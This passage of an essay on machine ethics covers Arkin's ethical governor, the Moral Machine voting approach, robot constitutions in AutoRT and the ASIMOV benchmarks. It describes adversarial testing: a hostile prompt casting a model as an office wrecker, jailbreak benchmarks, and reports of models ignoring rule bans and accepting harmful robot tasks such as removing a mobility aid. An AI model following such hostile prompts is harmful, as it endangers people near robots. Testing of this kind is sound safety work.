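0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The 2 is the number of deaths. The 50 and the 25 are penalties for underestimating the deaths and the damage, each by one level, and the 0.75 reflects the mission's moderate importance. As the score rises, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first, and at 100 it loses all its weapons. Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily and warned against using them in real missions.

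Sharkey compares this to a thermostat, which cuts off the heat at a set temperature, and suggests the name "weapons disabler" instead. He also criticizes Arkin's claim that a robot shows compassion by obeying the laws of war. By that standard, he writes, his refrigerator is compassionate because it has never kept food from his children.

Sharkey is right about the label, although Arkin and colleagues say in a footnote that the robot feels no guilt, because a politician is more likely to hear the word than to read the footnote. The mechanism may be worth having whatever it is called, since a weapon that has just killed people it did not expect to kill probably should stop firing. But its weights do not come from the laws of war, so the argument for borrowing law does not support them.

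### Arkin's reply

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (about 2013), Arkin responds to campaigners for a ban on such weapons by arguing that robots should be compared with real soldiers, whose record he considers dismal. Soldiers take revenge, panic and misread what they see. He cites the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, possibly because its crew interpreted new information to fit what they already believed. A robot need not be afraid, and it can wait to be sure of a target because it does not have to protect itself. He concludes that if robots eventually obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers do, using them would save civilian lives and might even be a duty.

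He describes his work, which has been tested only in simulation, as "baby-steps" towards that goal. He told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department meant to use the design.

Arkin is right that a robot could improve on human soldiers without being perfect. But whether it would is a factual question that a simulation supplying correct targets cannot settle. Sharkey replies in effect that bad behaviour by soldiers is a reason to train and supervise them better, and that a machine can go wrong in ways no human would. He also worries that nobody would clearly be accountable for a robot's mistakes. Arkin answers that a human must always bear responsibility, as with any other weapon. The governor permits an attack only after someone accepts responsibility, but this does not determine whether a court should blame that person for a programmer's error.

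Arkin and Sharkey disagree less about using such robots now than their language suggests. Arkin writes that existing law already forbids their use until someone shows that they can tell civilians from combatants and respond proportionately. He supports a moratorium until then, while Sharkey wants a permanent ban on robots that select and kill people on their own.

Arkin also thought that existing law seemed adequate for these weapons, at least at first glance. Governments still disagree about that. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argued at a conference in Geneva in November 2026 that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, while most governments there said those laws were not designed for automated targeting. Russia and the United States blocked the conference from opening treaty negotiations. Government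 experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument" that may or may not be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that one draft would mainly have clarified existing law and added new rules only "where necessary".

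## The Moral Machine: taking the rules from public opinion

No treaty covers whom a driverless car should hit when it can't avoid hitting somebody. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere asked the public through the Moral Machine, a website that presented the question as a game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, compared with eight respondents in the survey about the lift.

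A human driver decides what to do in a crash on the spot, often badly. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, pointed out that an automated car's decision comes from logic that programmers wrote months or years earlier. Better sensors would not remove the need to make these decisions in advance. A car waiting at a red light with traffic on every side can't escape a lorry whose driver isn't looking, however early it detects the lorry.

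### Thirteen crashes at a time

Visitors to the site judged crashes in sets of 13. Each crash had two possible outcomes, and visitors clicked on the one they preferred. In one example, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy riding in it.

One crash in each set was random. The other twelve tested preferences about the sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number of the possible victims, with two crashes for each. The program also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one of the groups was inside it, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let Awad and colleagues estimate the effect of each feature averaged over all the others.

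Awad and colleagues express each effect as the probability of sparing one group minus the probability of sparing the other. For age the difference was 0.49, so the young group survived in about three out of four choices between young and old. Respondents also had very strong preferences for saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer. Their preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people were weaker. Among the individual characters, respondents spared criminals less often than dogs.

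The researchers then grouped 130 countries by their preferences. The Western group contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern group contains countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern group, where the preference for sparing humans over pets was weaker.

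Some of these differences correlate with social conditions. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for saving people of high status. Respondents in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, presumably because they see rules broken more often.

### What the answers were for

Awad and colleagues say they wanted to measure what societies expect and to start a worldwide conversation. They write that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy", and that policymakers should not treat the data as a final record of those preferences. In Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed*, Edmond Awad said "We don't know yet" about how cars should decide.

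The paper ends more boldly, describing machine ethics as a chance for people to decide what is right and "make sure that machines, unlike humans, unerringly follow these moral preferences". That would make the preferences a rather strict code of ethics.

Awad and two other members of the team had already helped to build such a code. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) wrote that the same data could be used "to automate decisions". This was the first publication to use the data, so the team was working on a rule before it had published the survey results. The philosopher Travis LaCroix, who criticises the step from describing public opinion to making rules from it, mistakenly dates the proposal to a month after those results.

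### Turning answers into votes

Like the Bristol researchers, Noothigattu and colleagues start from the lack of agreed ethical principles, but they turn to people's opinions instead of fiction, in four steps:

1. Ask many people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. From each person's answers, learn a model that predicts what that person would choose in other cases.
3. Combine all the models into one.
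4. When a new dilemma arises, choose the outcome that the combined model ranks highest.

They used 18.3 million answers from 1.3 million visitors. Their program describes each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or dogs it affects and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. A voter's model is a list of 23 weights. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome's score, and the scores give the chance that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z:

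P(x over z) = Φ(score of x − score of z)

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, equals 0.5 when the scores tie, 0.84 when x leads by one point and 0.98 when x leads by two. The learning program searches for the weights that make a voter's answers most probable. The researchers combine the models by averaging their weights.

Averaging can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose three voters must choose between saving two adults and saving one child, and each gives points for every person saved.

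| | Points per adult | Points per child | Two adults | One child | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Adults |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Adults |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 | Child |
| Average | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Child |

Two of the three voters would save the adults, but the averaged model saves the child because the third voter's weight is so large. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that many common voting rules, applied to the averaged model, would all accept its highest-scoring outcome. A car therefore needs to do only one sum in an emergency. But the proof takes the averaged model as given, so it doesn't rule out a result like the one in the table.

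To find out how often averaging changes the result, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a simulated vote among the individual models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two methods gave the same result in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% of tests with ten. What they call accuracy is only how closely the averaged model matches the many individual models. They acknowledge that nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on those dilemmas.

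The individual models are also unreliable, because each visitor gave about 14 answers, too few to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with only 10 weights per voter, models built from 30 answers per voter produced the same winner as the voters' true preferences 84.3% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many voters, and they point to later work that improves the models by pooling information across voters.

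They intend the vote only as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. In those cases, the program always chooses the outcome with the higher score. Three in four answers favored sparing the younger person, but the program would sacrifice the older person every time, all else being equal.

### What the German commission decided

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published rules for driverless cars in 2017. In 2018, Awad and colleagues described them as the only official guidelines so far on such choices and compared them with their own results.

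| Choice | Moral Machine respondents | German rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human or animal | Strongly favoured humans | Human life has priority |
| Many or few | Strongly favoured the many | No clear position |
| Young or old | Strongly favoured the young | No distinctions by age or other personal features |
| Passengers or pedestrians | Slightly favoured pedestrians | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved |

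Germany's rules would forbid a car that had to hit either a child or a pensioner from using their ages to decide, while the voting program would have the car hit the pensioner. The ban makes sense if everyone has an equal claim to protection, and a count of preferences does not refute that idea. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers may reject the public's view. But they warn that officials would have to explain why, and they predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They may be right, although a game about imaginary crashes is weak evidence of how people would react to a real one.

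Even on animals, respondents only partly agreed with the German rule. They ranked criminals below dogs, but the rule gives a criminal's life priority over a dog's.

Noothigattu and colleagues could comply with the German ban by deleting some of their 23 numbers. They ask whether sex and profession should help to determine "who lives and who dies", and expect the choice of features to be a major difficulty for any system that learns ethics from data. But deleting a feature would overrule the voters, so it would need a reason that did not come from the vote.

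### The case for asking the public

Awad and colleagues argue that neither engineers nor ethicists should choose the rules alone. Even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave in a crash, their agreement would be useless if the public rejected it and refused to buy the cars. This is a problem for the Andersons' approach, in which a handful of ethicists supply the answers. People who share the road with these cars also have some claim to a say in how the cars distribute risk, whether or not they buy one.

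Awad and colleagues want manufacturers at least to know the moral preferences of the countries where they design their systems. But a car that followed local opinion would also build in local injustice. If people in unequal countries put a higher value on executives' lives, for example, the car would add to the inequality that may have produced that preference.

Noothigattu and colleagues cite an argument by Conitzer and others that combining many people's moral views may produce a better system than following any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. This works for mistakes that people make independently, but averaging preserves a prejudice that most of them share.

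The voting method is easier to defend outside crash dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a version for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, who knew the work and were affected by the results. Some answered as many as 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

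In a related project on kidney exchange, Freedman and others used answers from 289 online workers only to break ties between plans that already matched as many patients as possible, so the public's preferences could affect which patients received kidneys but not how many. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) mentions more ambitious uses for automated ethical decisions, including advice to judges and, more controversially, governments that want to appear more legitimate.

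### What a click leaves out

A click records a preference but not the reason for it. One person might save a child over a pensioner because the child has more years to live, and another might make the same choice because adults have a special duty to protect children. The first person would probably also save a 30-year-old over a 60-year-old, while the second would see no reason to. A third might always let the car go straight on, which Awad and colleagues say respondents were free to do. The voting program averages the preferences of all three people.

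The site also gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore age. People who held that view might click at random, which would weaken the measured preference for the young without reversing it, because random clicks favour each side equally often. Their demand for equal treatment would then look like indifference in the data. Visitors could not ask the car to choose by lottery either, which some people might think fairer than any ranking.

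The game also removed uncertainty. Visitors knew who was in the road and who would die. Awad and colleagues admit that this certainty is technologically unrealistic but say it was necessary to keep the project manageable. Goodall's main example is closer to what a car would face. On a two-lane bridge, an oncoming bus veers into the car's path. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on for a moderate crash, or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course, but otherwise causes a worse one.

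Goodall suggests a simple formula, in which the car multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected harm of a path = sum over outcomes of (severity × probability)

Suppose the head-on crash has a severity of 5 and the failed attempt to squeeze past has a severity of 8. If there is a 90% chance that the bus will not correct itself, squeezing past has an expected harm of 7.2, so the car should accept the head-on crash. If the chance is 50%, the expected harm falls to 4 and the car should try to squeeze past. Goodall considers the severity numbers the hardest part morally, because they put death, injury and property damage on one scale. The Moral Machine results are of little use in setting these numbers, since its scenarios involved only certain death, not injuries.

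The sample was also skewed, since most users were men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college. To test whether this mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the country's population. All but one of the effects kept their direction and order. Older respondents also preferred to spare the young. The main preferences therefore probably don't come from an excess of young men, at least in the United States. Reweighting can't supply the views of people who have no internet access or choose not to play the game, and Awad and colleagues don't claim that it can.

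### Whether a dilemma has a right answer

A better survey could, in principle, correct all of these faults. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects that even with a perfect survey, researchers who check a machine against such data treat what people prefer as a stand-in for what is right. They then report how ethical the machine is, but they have measured how closely it agrees with a group of people on average.

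LaCroix thinks that programming a car to pick the popular answer to a dilemma misunderstands what dilemmas are for. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 while discussing abortion. Most people would turn the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone off a bridge to stop it, although both acts kill one to save five. Philosophers can use this contrast to look for the moral difference between the two acts. LaCroix says the most that follows is that if people have these intuitions, a certain theory explains why. Stoner and Swartwood, who defend trolley cases against the charge that they are unrealistic, say the cases are meant to shape an audience's beliefs in specific ways.

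LaCroix also overstates the case in writing that dilemmas have no right answer by design. A case can be hard and still have an answer, and a utilitarian would say that many trolley problems are not even hard. LaCroix concedes in a footnote that dilemmas could serve as a test if someone established that utilitarianism was correct, so the objection is about the limits of current knowledge. Some of the Moral Machine's crashes are not dilemmas anyway, since few people would hesitate to save a baby rather than a cat.

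Someone who doubts that there are any moral facts might reply that social acceptability is then the best available measure, which makes the Moral Machine data the right tool. LaCroix accepts this but says it misses the point, because researchers often present a finding about society as a finding about ethics. So a company could honestly advertise a car as doing what most respondents preferred, but not as more ethical than its competitors' cars.

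LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, extend the argument to every ethics benchmark and conclude that a valid one is impossible. A benchmark needs correct answers, so anyone who builds one for ethics assumes that moral facts exist and that people can know them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. One objection is that a program can learn to recognise unicorns although there are none. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the program learns from pictures of unicorns, and the pictures exist. A program could likewise learn people's moral conventions, which are also real, but its score would measure how closely it follows those conventions.

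They add that the argument holds even if moral facts exist, because the real world keeps producing rare situations that no test set contains, and a mistake in one of them can kill someone. This is a good reason not to certify a machine as ethical based on a high score. It is a weaker reason to call benchmarks impossible, because a driving test also leaves out most of what can happen on a road and still identifies some people who shouldn't drive.

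Both papers object that the voting proposal derives an "ought" from an "is", since the fact that people want something does not make it right. Noothigattu and colleagues could reply by adding the premise that a vote is a fair way to decide when nobody knows the right answer. Elections work like this, and the losers can accept a result as binding while still thinking it mistaken. But this premise would only support the claim that the code was chosen fairly, not that it is correct. The Moral Machine was also a poor election, because visitors did not know that they were voting on a rule, nobody debated the options, and no court protected the people whom the majority ranked last.

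The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* counts training machines on people's judgements about trolley cases among the field's "obviously ludicrous things". That is a harsh criticism, because the method's designers propose it only for cases where the brakes have failed and the law does not settle what the machine should do.

### What language models are scored against

Researchers now test language models on moral questions, and they too must choose where the reference answers come from. *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, by Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, describes several of these tests. MoralBench adapts two instruments from moral psychology and scores a model against the answers that large groups of people gave. The LLM Ethics Benchmark also uses parts of the World Values Survey and some standard dilemmas, and compares models with human baselines. Both take their reference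 answers from what people say, as a test built on the Moral Machine would.

The Greatest Good Benchmark compares models with people without assuming that either is correct. The researchers found that many models strongly endorse caring about everyone's welfare impartially but reject harming some people to help others. This combination does not fully match the views of ordinary people or the standard positions in philosophy. If the researchers had taken the public's average as the right answer, they would have had to count the difference as the models' mistake. It could as easily be an improvement, and deciding which it is would take a moral argument about when harm is justified.

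Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan accept that many moral questions lack a single correct answer, but see this as a difficulty that benchmarks must overcome. They also think machine ethics has concentrated too much on dilemmas. Most people considering a household robot want to know whether it would interrupt its task to stop a child from falling downstairs. Agreement that it should would not prove a moral fact, as LaCroix and Luccioni would insist, but a manufacturer doesn't need that proof to reject a robot that would continue its task instead.

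## Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

Vanderelst and Winfield had to turn the word "harm" into a distance from a table before their robots could act on Asimov's laws. A developer who directs a robot with a language model can write the rule in ordinary English without defining "harm" this way. The developer puts the rule and a description of the room in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The model then judges whether an action would break the rule.

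Researchers at Google DeepMind call such a list of rules a robot constitution. They took the idea from Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a language model criticises and corrects its own output using written principles.

This removes much of the work that limited earlier codes. The 2019 Bristol robot would have needed a new simulation to take privacy into account, but a language model has learned enough about privacy to apply a one-sentence rule to a half-open bathroom door. But the interpretation now happens inside the model. Anyone could inspect the Bristol robot's 1.5-metre threshold, and a model checker could test the program that used it. A language model's interpretation of harm is much harder to inspect, and it may change with the wording of the request.

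### Nine rules for an office robot

In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) used a constitution to control a fleet of robots that collected training data in four office buildings over seven months. Each robot had one arm, and most could drive around. In all, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks. The researchers believe these were the first robots controlled by a language model to drive around real buildings and propose their own goals.

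At each stop, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, described what the robot's camera saw. A language model was then prompted to suggest tasks. In a second prompt, a language model was told to reject unsuitable tasks and assign the rest to a human operator or one of the robot's own programs. Both prompts contained the constitution.

| Type of rule | What the rules require |
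|---|---|
| Foundational | Do not injure a human being. Protect yourself, unless that would injure someone. Obey human orders, unless that would break either of the other two rules. |
| Safety | Attempt no tasks involving people, animals or other living things. Do not handle sharp or electrical objects. |
| Embodiment | Lift nothing heavier than a book. Attempt nothing that needs two arms. |
| Guidance | Follow the human's command, if there is one. |

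The foundational rules are Asimov's laws with two changes. Ahn and colleagues removed the duty to prevent harm because their robots could do so little. An AutoRT robot that saw someone walking towards a hole would not have had to step in, although stepping in was the Bristol robots' main job. Ahn and colleagues also put self-protection above obedience, because they thought people's requests endangered the robots more than the robots endangered people.

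The second change happens to answer Susan Anderson's objection to the laws. Under AutoRT's order of priorities, Andrew could have refused when the bullies told him to take himself apart. But Ahn and colleagues changed the order to suit their robots' situation, not because they thought a robot had a right to refuse.

The nine rules conflict if read literally. If someone orders the robot to fetch a knife, a foundational rule requires it to obey, but a safety rule forbids it to touch the knife, and the list gives neither priority. The prompt also included examples of good answers, some of which break the rules. One approves watering a plant, which is a living thing, and another approves putting beans into a coffee grinder, which is usually electrical.

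A program that applied the rules as strict logic would have rejected both tasks. A language model can handle them because it interprets the rules more as a person would, and infers that the rule about living things was probably not meant for potted plants. That inference is sensible, but it means that nobody can predict what the robot will do from the nine rules alone.

### What the rules filtered out

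To test the filter, Ahn and colleagues reviewed 259 suggested tasks from 64 scenes and judged 228 acceptable. The filter let through 214 tasks, 200 of them acceptable, which raised the acceptable share from 88% to 93%.

The filter caught 17 of the 31 unacceptable tasks. It also rejected 28 acceptable ones, which the researchers accepted because they preferred a filter that rejected too much to one that rejected too little. The 14 unacceptable tasks it missed were all meant for human operators to perform by remote control, and the operators refused them.

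A harder test used five scenes containing people, sharp objects or lifelike toy animals. The researchers tried three prompts for getting a model to suggest tasks. One contained the constitution, one had no rules, and a hostile one described the model's job as taking an office apart, with examples such as poking someone with a pen. The table shows the share of tasks that were acceptable after each kind of filter.

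| Filter | Hostile prompt | Prompt without rules | Prompt with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 18% | 70% |
| Without rules | 26% | 15% | 67% |
| With constitution | 87% | 57% | 83% |

When neither prompt contained the rules, only 5 of the 34 tasks that passed the filter were acceptable. When both prompts contained them, 25 of 30 were acceptable, which still left one in six unacceptable. The filter worked best on the hostile prompt's suggestions, probably because harmful plans, such as poking someone with a pen, are easy to recognise.

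In these percentages, a task counted as unacceptable if it was dangerous or if the robot could not physically do it, so trying to peel a banana with one arm was as much a failure as picking up a knife. The researchers wrote the rules and labelled the tasks themselves, which is reasonable for a first trial but doesn't show that anyone else would have judged the same tasks unacceptable.

The model sometimes broke rules in its prompt. When someone asked how it would clean up a mess, it suggested unplugging a cable from the electronics on a desk, although the prompt banned electrical objects. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt can't guarantee that the model will follow its rules, so people still have to supervise. About 95% of the robots' attempts were simple picks by a fixed program.

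### Turning injuries into test questions

A robot in a home or a hospital would need more rules than the nine written for a one-armed office robot. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used language models to come up with them. Two of the five researchers, Pierre Sermanet and Alex Irpan, had also worked on AutoRT. The team developed a method for generating constitutions and a large set of test questions, called the ASIMOV benchmark, which they used to find out which constitution worked best.

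The benchmark covers semantic safety, which means avoiding dangers that a robot can avoid only if it understands what things are. For example, a collision sensor would not detect a problem if a robot set a plastic tub on a hot stove, because the robot would not have bumped into anything.

Sermanet and colleagues started from images of real scenes and hospital injury reports, then used text and image generators to produce new situations in which something could go wrong. For example, an image generator could add a toddler to a picture of a kitchen, and a language model could write instructions that a robot might receive there, some harmless and some dangerous. A report of a fall from a chair could become a question about whether to pass a light bulb to someone standing on a chair. The collection contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions.

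Hospital reports are a good source because the injuries really happened, most of them probably during ordinary activities rather than in dilemmas like the trolley problem. But the reports cover only harm that sends somebody to a doctor. They would not include the lie that Jonas considered telling Mr Smith, or a robot that lets a visitor look through its owner's letters. They also describe accidents in a world with very few robots, so researchers can't learn much from them about injuries that only a robot would cause.

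### Asimov's first law and the surgeon

A language model can also use a situation to write a rule that would prevent the harm in it. These rules overlap and quickly become too numerous for a prompt, so Sermanet and colleagues have a model merge them into shorter lists.

Merging rules makes them more general, so they cover more situations but are harder to apply. A rule against putting plastic on a hot stove is easy to apply, but a rule against creating hazards requires the model to recognise each hazard itself. The researchers compared constitutions of different lengths to study this trade-off.

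In another step, auto-amending, a model revises a rule that would give the wrong answer in some cases. Sermanet and colleagues illustrate this with Asimov's first law. A flat ban on injuring people would forbid a surgical robot from cutting into a patient, so the law must be revised to allow surgery.

The table shows how such revisions might continue. Only the surgery case comes from the paper.

| Rule | Case that causes trouble |
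|---|---|
| Do not injure a human being. | A patient needs an operation. |
| Do not injure a human being, except to prevent greater harm. | The patient understands the risks and has refused the operation. |
| Do not injure a human being, except to prevent greater harm and with that person's consent. | The patient is unconscious and will die without the operation. |

Each revision fixes one case but adds words that need interpreting, such as "greater" and "consent". The third version raises the dispute over autonomy that the Andersons spent years on. The first revision may make little difference, because most people would not say that a surgeon injures a patient by operating, and a language model that uses words as people do may already read the law that way. Amendments matter more if the model tends to take rules literally.

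Auto-amending resembles GenEth, which also revises a principle whenever a case shows that it gives the wrong answer. GenEth needs an ethicist to supply each case and the right answer, but in auto-amending a model can supply both, so the process can cover far more cases than an ethicist could. The model can also repeat the same mistake across those cases. For example, if it fails to identify reading a resident's letters as wrong, it is unlikely to amend the rules to forbid it.

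### What a score of 84.3% means

To compare constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues had a model judge whether actions were desirable, both with different constitutions in its prompt and without one. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model's answers matched reference answers from people.

The model scored highest, at 84.3%, with a generated constitution. It scored lower with no constitution and with rules that people had written, including Asimov's laws. As the researchers say, these scores measure alignment with human preferences. Even with the best constitution, the model disagreed with the human answers on about one question in six.

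The 84.3% is the average of two scores, one under normal conditions and one under adversarial conditions, with prompts designed to make the model behave badly. A constitution that scored 90% under normal conditions and 78.6% under adversarial ones would have the same average as one that scored 84.3% in both. Someone choosing rules for a robot in a locked laboratory would care mostly about the normal score, while the maker of a robot that takes orders from strangers would care a good deal about the adversarial score.

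Unsurprisingly, Asimov's laws did worse. They don't protect pets or furniture, and they require a robot to obey any order that doesn't hurt a human. Under the second law, a robot told to put a phone in the microwave should do so unless it foresees that the smoke might harm somebody. The duty to obey is also poorly suited to a model that is about to receive hostile instructions.

The generated rules also had an advantage, because a similar process produced both the rules and the questions from the same kinds of images and reports. The rules would tend to cover the topics of the questions even if no question matched a situation used to generate them. The Andersons' test of GenEth had a similar weakness. A fairer test would use situations collected by an unrelated team, for instance from a year of complaints in a care home.

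### Who supplied the answers

The paper attributes the reference answers to human voting, but its main text does not identify the voters. This matters less for some questions than for others. Almost anybody would agree that a robot should not put a plastic tub on a hot stove. But parents, nurses and grandmothers might disagree about whether it should move a grandmother's medicines out of a visiting child's reach without asking her.

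Majority voting also hides how divided people were. If three out of five voters call an action undesirable, the reference answer is the same as if all five had. A model that gives the minority's answer then loses as much credit as one that gets the hot stove question wrong. Emma's drink would be a poor question for such a test because the people polled about it were divided.

Publishing the votes would let researchers report a model's agreement with near-unanimous answers separately from its agreement with narrow majorities, much as the Andersons suggested recording the size of each majority. A low score would be alarming where the vote was nearly unanimous, but where it was close, it might mean only that the model's answers matched the minority view.

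The number of situations can't make up for missing information about the voters. Programs generated the half a million situations, so that figure is not evidence that people made half a million judgements. Even if they had, LaCroix and Luccioni's objection to ethics benchmarks would still apply.

### From preferences to physical limits

The second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, published by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, relies less on preferences. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for regulating robots after they go into use, describes the benchmark's three parts. One tests whether models understand how likely and how severe an injury would be. Another tests whether they obey a particular robot's limits, such as how much force it may use or how far it may reach. The third tests whether they notice a danger developing in a video.

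The second part tests whether models obey explicit limits, which can be checked without settling any ethical question. For example, a robot told to lift no more than five kilograms has broken the rule if it picks up eight. *ARC* reports that every leading model in the study broke such limits at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's body, the physics and an image together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Their makers have since replaced all three, so the current figure may be much lower.

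This kind of failure doesn't come from the lack of an agreed code. A robot that can't reliably keep to a weight limit won't reliably follow a constitution either, however good the rules are.

The developers describe a remedy on their site, *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*. They trained models to reason in writing about a robot's limits before answering, and report that this gave the best results so far on keeping to those limits. The written reasoning also lets a person see which limits the model considered, much as the Bristol robot's log showed which rule had applied. But the reasoning may leave out what determined the answer, whereas the log recorded the actual comparisons.

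### The Gemini robots of 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, together with another test, ASIMOV-Agentic. In the system, an embodied reasoning model called ER 2 plans and supervises, and a vision-language-action model turns images and instructions into movements. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the test measures whether the planner will refuse to request unsafe movements, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when uncertain.

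Asking for help would be useful in the Andersons' contested cases, which their robot could not recognise. But a robot can be certain of the facts and still face a dispute. If it knows that the bottle contains whisky, that Emma wants it and that her doctor objects, it may have no factual uncertainty to report. Questions also take up people's time. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends weighing the value of asking for help against the delay and the burden on whoever has to answer.

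Google calls ER 2 "our safest model" in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, citing gains in following safety instructions and in a test of human proximity. The model can detect a person who comes too close and stop the robot. In the model's documentation, Google DeepMind (2026) also reports gains on other tests of semantic safety, but says that ER 2 complies with the company's policies on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model.

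"Safest" compares ER 2 only with Google's other models. Stopping near people is plainly relevant to safety, but a buyer could easily take the word to cover everything a robot might do in a home, and the evidence is narrower. As humanoid.guide points out, it also comes from the company's own release, without independent test results.

In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new vision-language-action model and listed safety among its improvements. The release came with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether robots resist instructions designed to get a model to break its own rules. The test contains several hundred dangerous requests disguised as normal ones, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

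The company also announced that Gemini 4 Argon had resisted 99.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 82% for ER 2. This would reduce failures from nearly one in five to one in 200. 凤凰网 presents both figures as results on the new test, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the company did not identify the 99.5% as an ASIMOV-Jailbreak score.

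Either way, the figure is for Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model being announced, which a hurried reader could miss. The company was careful to describe the new test as a measure of jailbreak resistance, not of robot safety in general. The distinction matters because a robot that refused every request would resist all jailbreaks but would also leave a patient without her medicine.

### Tests by outsiders

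Researchers outside the large developers have chosen their rules differently. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt and colleagues (2024) took their standards mainly from widely held prohibitions on discrimination, violence and crime. They gave language models tasks a robot might face around people, such as deciding how close to stand, which facial expression to show, and how to help in a rescue or at home.

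Some models treated people differently because of who they were, for example by rating "mute" people, but not "able-bodied" people, as untrustworthy. Models also accepted harmful instructions, including one to take away a person's mobility aid. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But the choice of rules is still sound, because discrimination is illegal in many places, so a manufacturer can't easily dismiss a finding of it as a difference of opinion with some anonymous voters.

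The right answer can depend on the situation. A robot should not take a wheelchair from someone who needs it, but a nurse might reasonably ask it to move an empty one away from a bed. A robot that knew only the words of the request would have trouble telling these cases apart.

*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a September 2026 test on real machines. A group called Robocurve let GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 control pairs of robot arms, and repeatedly asked for five hazardous tasks. The testers recorded 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If they divided the trials evenly among the models and tasks, that model refused the task every time, and there were only two refusals in the other 280 trials.

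Robocurve didn't need an agreed code for this, because hardly anyone thinks a robot should stab or poison people on request. The low number of refusals is therefore more worrying than a low score on disputed questions would be. The number of refusals doesn't measure how often the arms would have hurt somebody, since an arm that doesn't refuse a task can still fail at it. A controller built only to produce movements may also have no way to refuse.

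The result casts doubt on the idea that robots will be safe once their models have good values. A model that has learned to refuse a dangerous request in conversation may not recognise the same request when it is given as a task for a robot arm. The models may also have judged correctly that a test with props was harmless, but a robot needs to be very sure of that judgement before acting on it.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) lists several of the many other tests that now exist, including SafeAgentBench, which tests whether models plan tasks safely, and BadRobot, which tests jailbreaks. IS-Bench covers precautions that a household robot should take before and after a step in its work, such as turning off the stove after cooking. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* notes that what counts as safe in IS-Bench depends on its own list of task types and on the simulated robot. The same could be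 said of every benchmark here, including the ASIMOV ones.

Outsiders don't always keep the test separate from the product either. *LEASH* (2026) introduces both RoboRisk, a benchmark for robots that run on general-purpose models, and a safety layer that developers can add to such robots. The researchers built the layer to address the risks that RoboRisk measures, so a good score would be more convincing if someone else had written the questions.

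### When one company writes the rules, the test and the robot

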